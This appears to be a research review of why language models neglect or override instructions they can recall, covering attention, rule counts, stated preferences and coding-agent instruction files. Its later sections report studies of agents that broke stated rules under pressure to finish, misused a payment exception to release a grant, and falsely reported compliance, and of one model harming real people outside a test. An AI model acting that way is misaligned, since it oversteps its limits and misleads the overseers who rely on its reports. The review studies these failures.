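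The disagreement comes partly from the difference in tasks. Looking up a code takes one good match, while solving a problem takes several steps that must each draw on the right text. Liu grants that length may still harm reasoning. Visible blank spaces cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on multiple-choice questions from 59.1 to 36 percent at only 4,096 tokens, while ordinary neutral text lowered it to 57.5. The larger commercial models in Du and colleagues' study also lost less accuracy than the small open ones. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o's score on school mathematics fell 7 points and Gemini 2.0's rose 6.

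Following an instruction is closer to solving a problem than to looking up a code, since the model has to apply the tax rule in a calculation. Du and colleagues found that the model did better when it first recited the relevant text and then solved the problem from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's score on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. The procedure makes the model retrieve the text and also removes everything else, so the result doesn't show whether the trouble was retrieval or the surrounding text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) attributes the trouble to retrieval, using a version of the Yuki test in which models must cite the sentence that supports their answer.

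Bansal and colleagues found that reasoning before the answer helped Qwen3 models find a one-line bug when they were shown little of the surrounding code, but made almost no difference when they were shown a lot, up to 10,000 lines. They argue that a reasoning step can pass on information from the target, here the bug, only to the extent that the step itself attends to the target. They acknowledge an exception, which is that a step that does match the target can bring it into the reasoning for later steps to use. For example, if an assistant happens to write "check the pricing rules" while reasoning, it has produced the cue that the customer's question would have supplied.

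### A setting for how far to follow the context

A model can find a statement in its context and still not use it. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the context contradicts what a model learned in training. A prompt might say that the capital of France is London and then ask for the capital. The researchers added an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely on it alone, and counted a success only when the model answered "Paris" under the first instruction and "London" under the second.

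Minder and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on this task and then copied parts of its internal activity from one kind of run into the other. Copying the output of attention in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from one city to the other. The answer from the context became likely only after layer 24, so the model seems to select a source before it produces the answer. A single direction in the activity of layer 16 largely controls that selection. The researchers removed the instruction from the prompt and manually set the value along this direction to 6 for the context or −6 for prior knowledge. The model then gave both correct answers 83 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent with the written instruction.

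The direction also worked in the ordinary version of the model, which had not been trained on the task and gave both correct answers 73 percent of the time, so it was not just a product of the extra training. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B have similar directions. Across versions of Llama, the better a version did at the task, the further apart its two settings were, with a correlation of 0.908.

A model could similarly find an instruction but leave it unused because it is set to rely on its habits. Nobody has shown this yet. The experiments concern facts, and Minder and colleagues leave open whether the same direction affects how models follow instructions. The direction also worked better when the model could copy its answer from the context than when it had to reason from it. And a general preference for the context over prior knowledge wouldn't explain why an assistant follows the customer's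 budget but neglects the company's tax rule, since both are in the context.

### How far the comparison with people holds

The comparison with inert knowledge suggests that the instruction is available to the model but stays unused because the trigger doesn't resemble it closely enough for the model to access it.

Availability has the firmest support, and the evidence is stronger for models than for people. Psychologists have to infer that a student still remembers a story, but an experimenter can see the instruction in a model's context. Models also answered direct questions correctly at least 98 percent of the time in both TriggerBench and the opera house test, which confirms that they can retrieve the text.

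The evidence that access depends on resemblance is good, but it comes mostly from questions about facts. Restoring shared words brought Llama 3.3 70B most of the way back to its score on direct questions, and the attention mechanism would produce this effect. Attention resembles the first stage of Gentner and colleagues' simulation of human recall, but that stage counts concepts, while a transformer learns its queries and keys, which can capture relations that don't depend on shared words. Llama found Yuki more than half the time from the word "Dresden" alone. Unlike Gentner and colleagues' stories, however, the questions about the opera house don't vary surface and structure separately.

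We have to check case by case whether the trigger resembles the instruction. The remark that made the cello relevant didn't mention it, but explicit rules often name what triggers them, as the tax rule does with the word "price". We should therefore expect a lack of resemblance to cause fewer failures with such rules. When they fail anyway, the reason may be that many other things in the context match just as well.

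Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion explains only some of the failures. Lack of access doesn't explain why the model wrote down the value of x2 and then couldn't find it, or why Sumida and colleagues' diary companion listed the right details and then left them out of its reply.

A more basic objection is that a model processes its whole context, including the instruction, for every token it writes, whereas a forgotten story is absent from a student's mind until something brings it back. Liu and colleagues made a similar point in 2023. Attention can technically reach any token equally well, so they called it surprising that models, like people, remember the first and last items of a list best.

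The objection is right about the mechanism. The students who failed to use the general's story mostly never thought of looking for it. A transformer with standard attention can't fail this way, because it compares every query with every key, including the keys of the tax rule. The rule goes unused because other text scores higher in that comparison. A model also doesn't forget the wording over time, and each new token gives it another chance to match the rule.

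But an instruction can be in view and still have little effect. An attention head that gives the rule 0.4 percent of its attention will mostly pass on other information. People can also overlook what is in front of them, as some of Duncan and colleagues' participants did with the plus and minus signs. That makes goal neglect a closer human parallel than the forgotten story, at least for the problem of access. A person may need something to start a search, but a model already searches at every step, so it needs a better match, less competing text, or training that gives the instruction more weight in any situation.

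## System-prompt adherence, salience and competing tasks

Developers already train models to give one part of the context, the system prompt, more weight than the rest. Chat software labels each message with a role, such as system, user or assistant, and joins the messages into one text for the model, with markers between them. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts found in software, reports that 64 percent have two messages, and that in 96 percent of those a system message comes before a user message. Coding agents treat a project's instruction file similarly. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), an agent looks for AGENTS.md when a session starts, adds its content to the prompt, and keeps it there throughout the session.

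Models have to be trained to give the system and user labels different priority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked system messages above user messages and trained a model to respect the ranking. They also tried writing the ranking into the system message, with "Priority 0" for the system and "Priority 10" for users. Training made the model far more robust than the written ranking did, though in some cases combining the two worked best. Companies now commonly train models this way, but *IHEval* (2025) notes that they rarely disclose what kinds of system prompts they train on.

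A ranking determines which of two conflicting instructions a model should follow. If the travel company's customer sets no budget, nothing the customer wants conflicts with the tax rule, so a model could have learned the ranking perfectly and still quote the price without tax. We therefore need to know whether anything conflicted with the rule in each measurement of adherence.

### Rules under pressure and rules that fade

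*Control Illusion* (2025) gave models one constraint in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the user's message. On average, GPT-4o followed the system prompt 40.8 percent of the time and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 45.8 percent, although GPT-4o-mini was worse at following a single constraint on its own. *OctoBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, collected rules that agents often break and paired them with requests that push the agent to break them. Low scores on such tests don't show how models treat a rule when nothing conflicts with it.

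*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) compares follow-up messages that apply pressure with neutral ones, using research briefs like Kruthof's. Under pressure, the share of Gemini Flash-Lite's runs that strayed from the brief jumped from 42.1 percent after the first turn to 78.9 percent after the second, and 86.8 percent by the fifth. There was no such jump with neutral messages. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21.1 percent. A sudden drop in adherence that depends on what the user asks for looks like the result of conflict, because the effect of length alone should build up gradually.

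Adherence also declines over a conversation when no other instruction conflicts with the rule. For *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected 1,446 rules that people had given to chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns." They used separate models to screen out rules that did not fit most tasks and combinations of rules that conflicted. In the simplest test, a simulated user states one rule in the first message and then asks ordinary questions for the rest of a 50-turn conversation. Across 11 models, the share of replies that followed the rule fell by 26 percent on average between the first and last turns. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of them, lost at most 12 percent.

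The decline was 38 percent when the user gave three rules at the start and 63 percent when the user added them one at a time. A reply counted only if it followed every rule in force, so scores would have dropped as the user went from one rule to three, even if the models had neglected nothing. The comparison is fairer once both kinds of conversation had three rules, and from then on models did worse when the rules had arrived one at a time. Some of the decline may also come from missing text, because the researchers cut the oldest turns whenever a conversation outgrew a model's context.

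In another version, the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns. Each time, compliance returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, and then fell faster than it had at the start. So a long conversation did not stop the models from following a new rule, but they followed each rule less as it got older.

When a model stops following an old rule, it probably returns to its ordinary way of writing. Canaverde and colleagues kept only rules that models break in at least 70 percent of replies when nobody states them, so every rule in the benchmark went against the models' habits. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a similar drift over 100 turns in models prompted to be sarcastic or cold. The sarcasm faded, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models, and all three models grew warmer under the cold prompt. The models' habits competed with the prompt at every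 turn, even though no other instructions conflicted with it.

One suspected cause is that the system prompt gets less attention as the conversation grows. Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed this in 2024 after finding significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) provides better evidence than a correlation, because its experiments changed the attention directly. The researchers gave a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the system prompt "answer only in French" and had it write 2,048-token texts. Only 31 percent of the texts were entirely in French, compared with 94 percent when the researchers increased attention to the system prompt.

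They also ran eight-turn conversations with a somewhat larger model, in which the user wrote in English. Extra attention raised the share of conversations in which the model replied only in French from 78 percent to as much as 91 percent, but with 32 conversations per condition this difference was not significant. As a side effect, the model also repeated more words from the instruction. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the results show that attention can be the cause, but not that it is the main cause in large models.

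### Many rules at once

System prompts usually contain many rules, and a model that follows each one fairly reliably may seldom follow them all. If it follows each rule with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance of following all *n* rules = *p*^*n*

A model that follows each rule 95 percent of the time would satisfy 10 rules at once 60 percent of the time and 80 rules at once less than 2 percent of the time. A model can therefore score low on complete compliance and still follow individual rules well.

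But the decline in practice is steeper than this. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, such as words to include or avoid. The last column of the table uses the formula to show how Claude Sonnet 5 would have done if its success rate per rule had stayed the same as with 10 rules.

| Number of rules | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5, by the formula |
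|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.0% | 91.9% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 59.4% | 82.5% | 75.0% | 88% |
| 40 | 11.9% | 31.2% | 23.8% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% | 60% |

Adding rules evidently made the others harder to follow. Five rules, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, were the same in every prompt, and by the time prompts had 80 rules, the models almost never followed all five. Inattention may not be the only reason. Rules can interfere with each other without contradicting each other, since having to fit dozens of required words into an essay makes it harder to keep to a set length.

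Eliav found no arrangement of the rules that prevented the collapse. When a list of 160 rules was moved from the system prompt to the user's message, the share that Claude Haiku followed rose 6.6 percentage points, and the share that Gemini followed fell 8.7.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, kept rules from interfering with each other by having GPT-4o mini replace particular words in meaningless text, with one rule for each word. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95 percent of the replacements correctly, but only about 18 or 19 rules when every word needed replacing. So accuracy depends on the number of rules, even when they are independent, and on how often the model has to apply them.

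Kutomanov also reviews earlier measurements. In IFScale (2025), models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. At 500, the best of 20 models included 68 percent of them, and when the lists were long, most errors were omissions. In MMMT-IF (2024), users added rules about the form of the answers during a 20-turn conversation about images. Average compliance fell from 81 percent at the first turn to 64 percent at the last, but repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised it by 22.3 points. So the models could follow many of the rules they had been breaking, and part of their trouble was finding rules scattered through the conversation.

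Results on realistic long prompts vary widely. AgentIF uses system prompts and requests from real applications, and the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30 percent of them. GPT-5 passed 77.9 percent of the expert-written conversations in AdvancedIF. The tests use different prompts, but differences in scoring may also contribute to the gap. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Harada and colleagues gave models up to ten formatting rules at once and found that a program checked compliance more strictly than a judging model did. With ten rules, the rate of full compliance was 65.7 percent when scored by the judging model and 21.3 percent when scored by the program. Canaverde and colleagues also used a judging model, but it assessed one rule at a time and judged 93.6 percent of test replies correctly.

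### Preferences that users have stated

People often tell an assistant about their tastes without turning them into rules. In an example from Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, a user mentions disliking jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers wrote 1,000 such pairs, choosing questions that a generic answer would probably get wrong, and put unrelated conversation between the preference and the question. In some runs they added a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. These are the results for questions about restaurants while traveling:

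| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

Without a reminder, Gemini did about equally badly at 10 and 300 turns, but apparently for different reasons. At 10 turns, it could find and use the preference when reminded, a clear case of inert information. At 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, it failed even with the reminder, which doesn't state the preference and so can help only if the model can still find it. At 10 turns, most failures without help were generic answers that showed no sign of the preference. With reminders and other aids, models more often acknowledged a preference and then contradicted it, or made one up.

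Claude 3 Sonnet followed a user's preference more often when the user also stated preferences on other topics. Only one of these preferences was relevant to the question, whereas Eliav's rules all applied to the same essay, so this finding may not contradict the results on long lists of rules. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the other preferences may have led the model to attend more to the user's preferences in general. In Duncan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people neglected a rule more often when the instructions also contained rules they didn't need.

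The problem persists in newer models. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and five other models on 1,300 preferences of invented users, with contexts of 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. GPT-5 followed preferences less well as the context grew, and also when users had only hinted at them. At 142,000 tokens, adding a one-sentence reminder helped it about as much as retrieving the relevant passages, but at 247,000 retrieval helped more. The other models, apart from GPT-5 mini, declined less with length, mainly because they rarely followed preferences in the first place.

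Guo and colleagues also tested whether models could transfer a preference to a related kind of product. For example, a user who buys cruelty-free cosmetics for ethical reasons might also want eco-friendly cleaning products. All the models did worse on these inferred preferences than on the original ones. But most did better on inferred preferences with a reminder than on original preferences without one. For these models, failing to consult the user's history was therefore a bigger obstacle than the extra inference, although for GPT-5 the inference was harder.

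A model can also keep following a user's preference after it has changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) found that all 25 leading models it tested chose outdated preferences more often than they would have if their errors were random. The user's later messages described a life change but never stated the new preference, so the models had to infer it. Tests of how well models follow stated preferences would not reveal this problem.

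### Instruction files for coding agents

Researchers can use instruction files to measure adherence in real work. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of such files from 268 software projects, and 6,541 commits (sets of changes) that agents made while those files were in force. They used a language model to extract explicit instructions that left visible evidence in the code, then generated small programs to check whether each commit complied. This gave them 2,053 instructions that they could test on at least one relevant commit.

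The average compliance rate was 59.8 percent, but few instructions had a rate near the average. For 54.4 percent of the instructions, agents complied in every relevant commit, and for 37.3 percent they complied in none. This is partly because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so their rate could only be 0 or 100 percent. But 86.2 percent of the instructions with at least five relevant commits also had a rate of 0 or 100 percent.

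Random lapses can't produce this pattern. If an agent had a 60 percent chance of following any instruction at each check, only about 9 percent of instructions checked five times would be always or never followed. Something about the instruction, the project or the agent must therefore persist across commits. Some instructions may ask for what the agent would do anyway, and others may go against a strong habit. Voria and colleagues had no commits made without the instruction for comparison, so even an instruction that was always followed may have had no effect.

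The checking programs could also create such a split, because a faulty program tends to give the same wrong verdict every time. When one of the researchers inspected 94 of them, only 71.3 percent correctly tested the intended behavior. The most common fault was to treat an example in the instruction as a strict requirement, which makes agents look less compliant. Many programs also reported compliance when they found no evidence either way, which makes agents look more compliant. They also examined whole files rather than the agent's edits, so older code could determine the result. The 59.8 percent figure is therefore rough, though *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an evaluation with a similar result, in which agents followed 67 percent of rules that they received only in the prompt.

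An instruction file can also have too much influence. In an experiment reported in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated file in about 90 percent of choices, so these agents can clearly use what the file contains. But an agent has to read a file before it can follow it. In another study, described in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents without a reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

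The same review describes 1,650 Claude Code sessions run by McMillan, who found that the organization of the instruction file had no detectable effect on compliance. The odds of compliance did fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session, though McMillan treats this finding as exploratory. Writing more functions also makes the context longer, so we can't tell whether the work itself or the additional text caused the drop.

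### Formatting rules and a second task

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal tested the effect of additional work more directly, by keeping a formatting rule the same and adding a task. Mittal took 90 prompts, six for each of 15 types of rule, from a public test called IFEval. Each prompt combines a writing task with a rule, such as writing an article entirely in capital letters. In the experimental versions, the prompt continues with "Additionally, please also complete the following" and a question from a standard benchmark. A program checked whether the whole reply obeyed the rule, and the drop is

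drop = compliance with the original prompt − compliance with a task added

The study covered three models and more than 8,000 prompts in all. The table shows how often they obeyed the rule.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One math problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
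| Three math problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five math problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| News article to summarize | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Mittal summarizes the drops as 2 to 21 percent, while those in the table range from 1.1 to 19.5 points. Every added task lowered compliance in every model, although none of the tasks conflicted with the rules. But adding more problems did not always lower it further, since DeepSeek and Llama followed the rule more often with three math problems than with one. The largest drops are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for o4-mini's compliance with five problems runs from 53.7 to 79.6 percent.

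Compliance fell much more for some types of rule than for others. With one math problem added, DeepSeek's compliance fell by 50 percentage points for rules that require an exact closing phrase and by 44 points for rules that set a number of bullet points. Llama's fell by 50 points for rules that require the reply to use the JSON data format. Compliance fell least for prohibitions. It didn't fall for any of the models on rules that forbid particular words, and only DeepSeek's fell on rules against commas, by 11 points. Each type had only six prompts, so a 50-point drop can come from three of them.

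Mittal attributes the difference to when each rule applies. A ban on commas applies to every token of the reply, so it has hundreds of chances to affect the output, and the comma-free text already written sets a pattern for the model to continue. A closing phrase is relevant only once, after hundreds of tokens about something else, more like a letter that someone means to mail on the way home.

However, a rule that applies often can also be broken often. If a model slipped at 1 percent of the places where it would normally put a comma, a reply with 50 such places would break the rule about 40 percent of the time. The near-perfect scores therefore imply that the ban on commas influences almost every step. Bans on particular words may simply be easier to follow because a reply can avoid a word by chance but will hardly ever end with an exact phrase by chance.

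The added task also changed what some rules could reasonably mean. In one prompt, the user asks for a rap song that ends with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and went on to the summary. In another, the user asks for exactly three dog names as bullet points and then asks an arithmetic question about balloons. The model gave three names and put the arithmetic in a separate list. The program marked both replies as failures, though many users would consider them correct.

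Mittal examined 187 replies that answered the added question correctly but broke a rule the model had obeyed before, and sorted them into five groups by how they failed. Four of the groups, containing 169 of the replies, consist mostly of cases in which the model applied the rule to one part of the reply and not to another. Some of these are real lapses. When one user wrote "Do not use commas in your response", DeepSeek avoided commas in a rewritten sentence but used two in the arithmetic. In other cases, the model may have taken the rule to cover only the first task. Compliance did drop, but the drop includes both neglected rules and rules whose scope had become unclear. Mittal also didn't ask the models to state the rules, so the study can't show that a neglected rule was inert in the strict sense.

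A further experiment combined up to five compatible rules with a short writing task and up to three math problems. With five rules and three problems, o4-mini satisfied all the rules in 32.5 percent of cases. Much of the shortfall comes from the number of rules, since o4-mini satisfied all five only 55 percent of the time even without math problems. By the formula for several rules, it followed each rule about 80 percent of the time with the three problems and 89 percent without them. The math problems had no consistent effect on DeepSeek, which scored 65 percent with none, 55 percent with one and 65 percent with three.

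### What the reminder changed

Mittal found that making the instruction more prominent restored compliance to between 90 and 100 percent. The revised prompt opens with the rule under the words "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", then gives the benchmark question, and ends with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Mittal attributes the recovery to salience.

But the new prompts also left out the original writing task. Instead of writing an article in capital letters and then answering a trivia question, the model only had to answer the question in capital letters. With a trivia question, the average reply shrank from 558 tokens to 248. The change also removed the doubt about which task the rule covered. Compliance was higher than with the original prompts in all 18 combinations of model and task, but a lighter workload could explain this as easily as a reminder. Mittal acknowledges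 changing the wording and placement of the rule at once, but doesn't mention removing the writing task.

The experiment with several rules is a fairer test because its prompts differed only in the closing reminder. The reminder raised average compliance by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect ranged from a gain of about 25 points to a loss of 30, but with about ten prompts per condition, much of that variation could be chance. These results suggest that a general reminder at the end of the prompt helps slightly. They don't show how much the heading at the top helps, since nobody tested it separately.

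Mittal also reports that formatting rules make models worse at the task itself, and that o4-mini's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 93 percent with one problem and no rule to 27 percent with three problems and a rule. Mittal didn't test three problems without a rule, so the fall can't be attributed to the formatting. Accuracy was also higher with five problems (53.7 percent) than with three, which is hard to explain if the heavier workload caused the fall.

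When both conditions had one problem, adding a rule lowered accuracy from 93.3 to 85.9 percent for o4-mini, from 87.8 to 84.4 for DeepSeek, and from 94.4 to 83.3 for Llama. These smaller losses may be partly due to scoring, because the program took the last number in a reply as the answer, and a postscript required by a rule could end the reply with a different number.

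## Instructions that are recalled and overridden

A model can override an instruction only when something conflicts with it. The math problems in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* didn't conflict with the formatting rules that models dropped, but several experiments from 2026 created such conflicts and checked whether the model could still recall the rule.

### Research plans under pressure

Kruthof's benchmark, DriftBench, contains 38 research briefs from 24 fields. Each brief has a research question, five to eight hard constraints and a few forbidden moves. One brief is about whether vaccine hesitancy predicts measles outbreaks in US counties, and it excludes counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Kruthof first posted the study in April 2026 as *Models Recall What They Violate* and later retitled it.

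Seven models wrote proposals from these briefs, in 2,116 runs. In the pressure runs, a scripted user followed the first draft with four turns pressing for improvements, starting with "Make it more novel and more publishable, but keep it feasible." In the neutral runs, the user wrote only "Continue." The system prompt told the models to refuse any change that would break a hard constraint and to say why. None of the user's requests required breaking a constraint, so a model could have met both the requests and the constraints.

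When asked, the models restated the constraints and forbidden moves with 97.3 percent accuracy. Almost all of the shortfall came from one model whose answers hit a length limit. Yet depending on the model, between 7.9 and 93.4 percent of pressure runs ended in a proposal that broke at least one hard constraint. The table shows the share of runs that did so for five of the models. The last column covers runs in which the user applied the same pressure, but two extra turns made the model review the brief.

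| Model | "Continue" only | Pressure | Pressure, with the brief restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.6% | 15.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.0% | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.6% | 76.3% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.6% | 93.4% | 92.1% |

Pressure increased departures from the constraints in every model. Forgetting the brief is an unlikely cause, because the models could restate it and even the longest conversation filled only 6.3 percent of the model's context window. If the models had forgotten the constraints, restating them should have helped. It helped Qwen a good deal but made almost no difference to Llama or Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from a constraint in 25 percent of pressure runs with or without the restatement.

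In a further experiment, a second model checked each draft and named any constraint it judged to be clearly broken. Flash-Lite's departure rate fell from 76.3 to 50 percent, while the rates for Llama, Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't change detectably. Flash-Lite improved when it was told which constraint its draft had broken, but hardly at all when it went over the whole list. It may have recalled the constraints without checking its draft against them.

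### Stretches and breaches

These rates depend heavily on which model judges the runs. The table uses Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. When GPT-5.4 judged the same pressure runs, the range rose to between 42.1 and 98.7 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 25 to 80.3 percent. The worst-scoring model also differed between judges.

Much of this disagreement comes from the scoring scale. A proposal gets 4 points if it fully respects every constraint and 3 if it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, and anything below 4 counts as a departure. Opus and GPT-5.4 gave most pressure runs a 3 or a 4, so a slightly stricter judge would count many more of them as departures. The judges agreed much more closely on how far pressure lowered each model's average score, differing by at most 0.18 points. The results are therefore good evidence that pressure has an effect, but they don't reliably establish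 the absolute departure rates.

Kruthof's name for the measure, the "knows-but-violates" rate, makes most of the cases sound more serious than they are. Opus classified 91.1 percent of the departing pressure runs as only stretching a constraint. GPT-5.4 found a clear breach in about a third of the runs it counted as departures. A stretch is weaker evidence of an override than a breach, since the model may have interpreted a loosely worded constraint generously.

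Human ratings better indicate how often pressure led to real breaches. Four people, including Kruthof, rated proposals without knowing which model had written them or under what conditions. They found an outright violation in 2 of 26 proposals written in a single reply (7.7 percent) and in 15 of 41 written under pressure (36.6 percent). These samples are small, and the raters differed in strictness. On the same 55 runs, one rater flagged 31 violations and another flagged 86.

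The human raters were also stricter than Opus, the judging model. Of the 486 constraints both checked, the human raters marked 27 as violated and Opus marked none. This may be partly because Opus also read the checklist at the end of each proposal, where the model that wrote the proposal marked itself as compliant. Kruthof had removed the checklists from the versions the human raters saw.

Those checklists were no use for finding departures. Across five commercial models, 282 constraint checks in the pressure and restatement runs found a stretch or a breach. Where the models' final checklists listed these constraints, they marked nearly all of them as satisfied and flagged none. A model openly proposed changing the constraint in only two cases. The system prompt required models to disclose any constraint they knowingly gave up, but because the checklists never flagged anything, they can't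 be used to tell whether a model had noticed the problem.

At least one departure was probably a slip. In the measles study, Flash-Lite's first draft excluded counties with fewer than 1,000 residents instead of 10,000. The user had not yet applied any pressure, and nothing in the later requests favored the lower number. The error remained in the final proposal, although the model gave the correct figure when asked to restate the brief after the fifth turn. The run still counts toward the "knows-but-violates" rate.

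### Rules that agents wrote down and then broke

Users in DriftBench never asked for anything that the constraints ruled out, but *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tasks that they can complete only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that lacks a second signature. It places 12 open-weight models in seven invented organizations with staff directories, internal documents, chat and work tools. In each of 97 scenarios, a user hands over a task and leaves. The correct response is to do the permitted part, stop and report.

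The rule appeared either in the user's request or in an internal document that the task pointed to. The researchers ran each version with and without pressure to finish. The pressure was general instructions to complete the work, a sentence in the request telling the agent not to leave it unfinished, and up to six automated messages that sent the agent back to work when it stopped. A program checked whether the protected item had changed, so these results don't depend on a judge's strictness. The table shows how often the agents broke the rule, averaged over the 12 models.

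| Where the rule appeared | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Hardly any model broke rules in documents at close to the average rate. Without pressure, six models broke them in 50 to 66 percent of runs, and the other six in 0.5 to 6.2 percent. Under pressure, gpt-oss-120b broke them in 89.7 percent of runs and GLM 5.3 in 1 percent. Some models almost always stopped, so the tasks don't force a violation. In versions without a rule, GLM 5.3 took the same action 94.3 percent of the time, so the models that stopped weren't simply reluctant to act.

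Almost none of the violations happened because the agent hadn't been shown the rule. In 98.3 percent of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. To check whether agents had also noticed the rule, Lee and colleagues had a model read a sample of the transcripts. In 87 of 98 cases (89 percent), the agent had stated the rule in its reasoning before acting. The sample included only tasks on which a model broke the rule under pressure but not without it, so the share may differ for other violations.

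In one of these transcripts, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. Gemma 4 12B stopped and reported this, but then received automated messages telling it to continue. The payment tool had an exception option for resending payments that a bank had returned. The model wrote that the documents reserved the option for returned payments, then used it to release the grant payment anyway. When the user had stated the signature rule in the request, the same model followed it through all six automated messages.

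Agents often justified such choices in writing. In a sample of 178 violations, including some of user-stated rules, agents explicitly weighed the conflict in 75 percent. The most common justification, in 83 percent, was the user's goal. But in 60 of the 178 cases, the agent falsely said in its final report that it had complied.

### Silent and acknowledged rule-breaking

Agents also break rules in the system prompt. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a toner cartridge supplier. The system prompt described an environmental regulation that favored certified suppliers, who charged almost twice as much as the others and delivered more slowly. The researchers varied the wording of the regulation, the fine for ignoring it and the pressure from colleagues.

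The models recommended an uncertified supplier in 6,743 classified replies and mentioned the regulation in 96 percent of them. In most of those, they argued that something else justified the choice, while in others they named the regulation and then ignored it. In the remaining 4 percent, they recommended a supplier on price, quality or delivery alone.

The 96 percent doesn't measure how often models override binding rules, because some versions of the prompt said the regulation was not mandatory. In those versions, choosing a cheaper supplier did not break it. Mentioning the regulation in a reply also doesn't prove that it influenced the choice, and a model may have considered the regulation without mentioning it.

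Silence accounted for 7 to 27 percent of each model's violations in the basic conditions, where nobody pressed the assistant, but for at most 5 percent when employees applied pressure and the prompt contained no extra order to obey the law. Some of the employees' messages mentioned the regulation, as in "I know what the regulation says", and so may have cued the models to recall it. We would expect this pattern if the instruction was inert in some of the silent cases.

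The effect of fines is better evidence that weight matters. When the prompt included the regulation's requirement for certified suppliers but no fine, 10 of the 12 models complied every time. Adding an unlikely audit and a small fine reduced Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100 to 34 percent and Gemma 4 31B's to 48 percent. Gemini's compliance returned to 100 percent when the fine was large and likely. The added text drew more attention to the regulation, so a failure to notice it can't explain the drop. The models seem to have treated a small fine as an acceptable expense.

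The gap between judgment and action also appears in more serious situations. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people outside a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute. In October, researchers at the institute reported on simulated replays of the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They let the model continue the task and separately asked it about the same situation. The model often answered that the conduct would harm real people, yet did it when working on the task. Five of the six other models showed a similar gap, although its size depended on how the researchers worded the question.

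This isn't a clear case of override. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which it went ahead contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the rest, the model may never have considered harm. Mythos 5 also often concluded, on poor grounds, that the people were simulated. A model that reasons this way has convinced itself that there is no harm, rather than weighing the harm and accepting it.

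### What outweighs the rule

These failures may occur because models defer to the latest request. This would fit DriftBench, where failures increased when the user began asking for improvements. Kruthof doubts that deference is the main cause, because identical requests affected models so differently. But models may differ in how much they defer, so deference could still be the main cause.

Lee and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. The agents read the document after receiving the user's request, so a simple preference for recent text would have favored the rule. In half of the tasks where a model broke the rule only under pressure, a violation occurred before any automated message arrived. Agents also seldom mistook these messages for the user's approval, doing so in only 4 of 91 sampled violations from runs with such a message.

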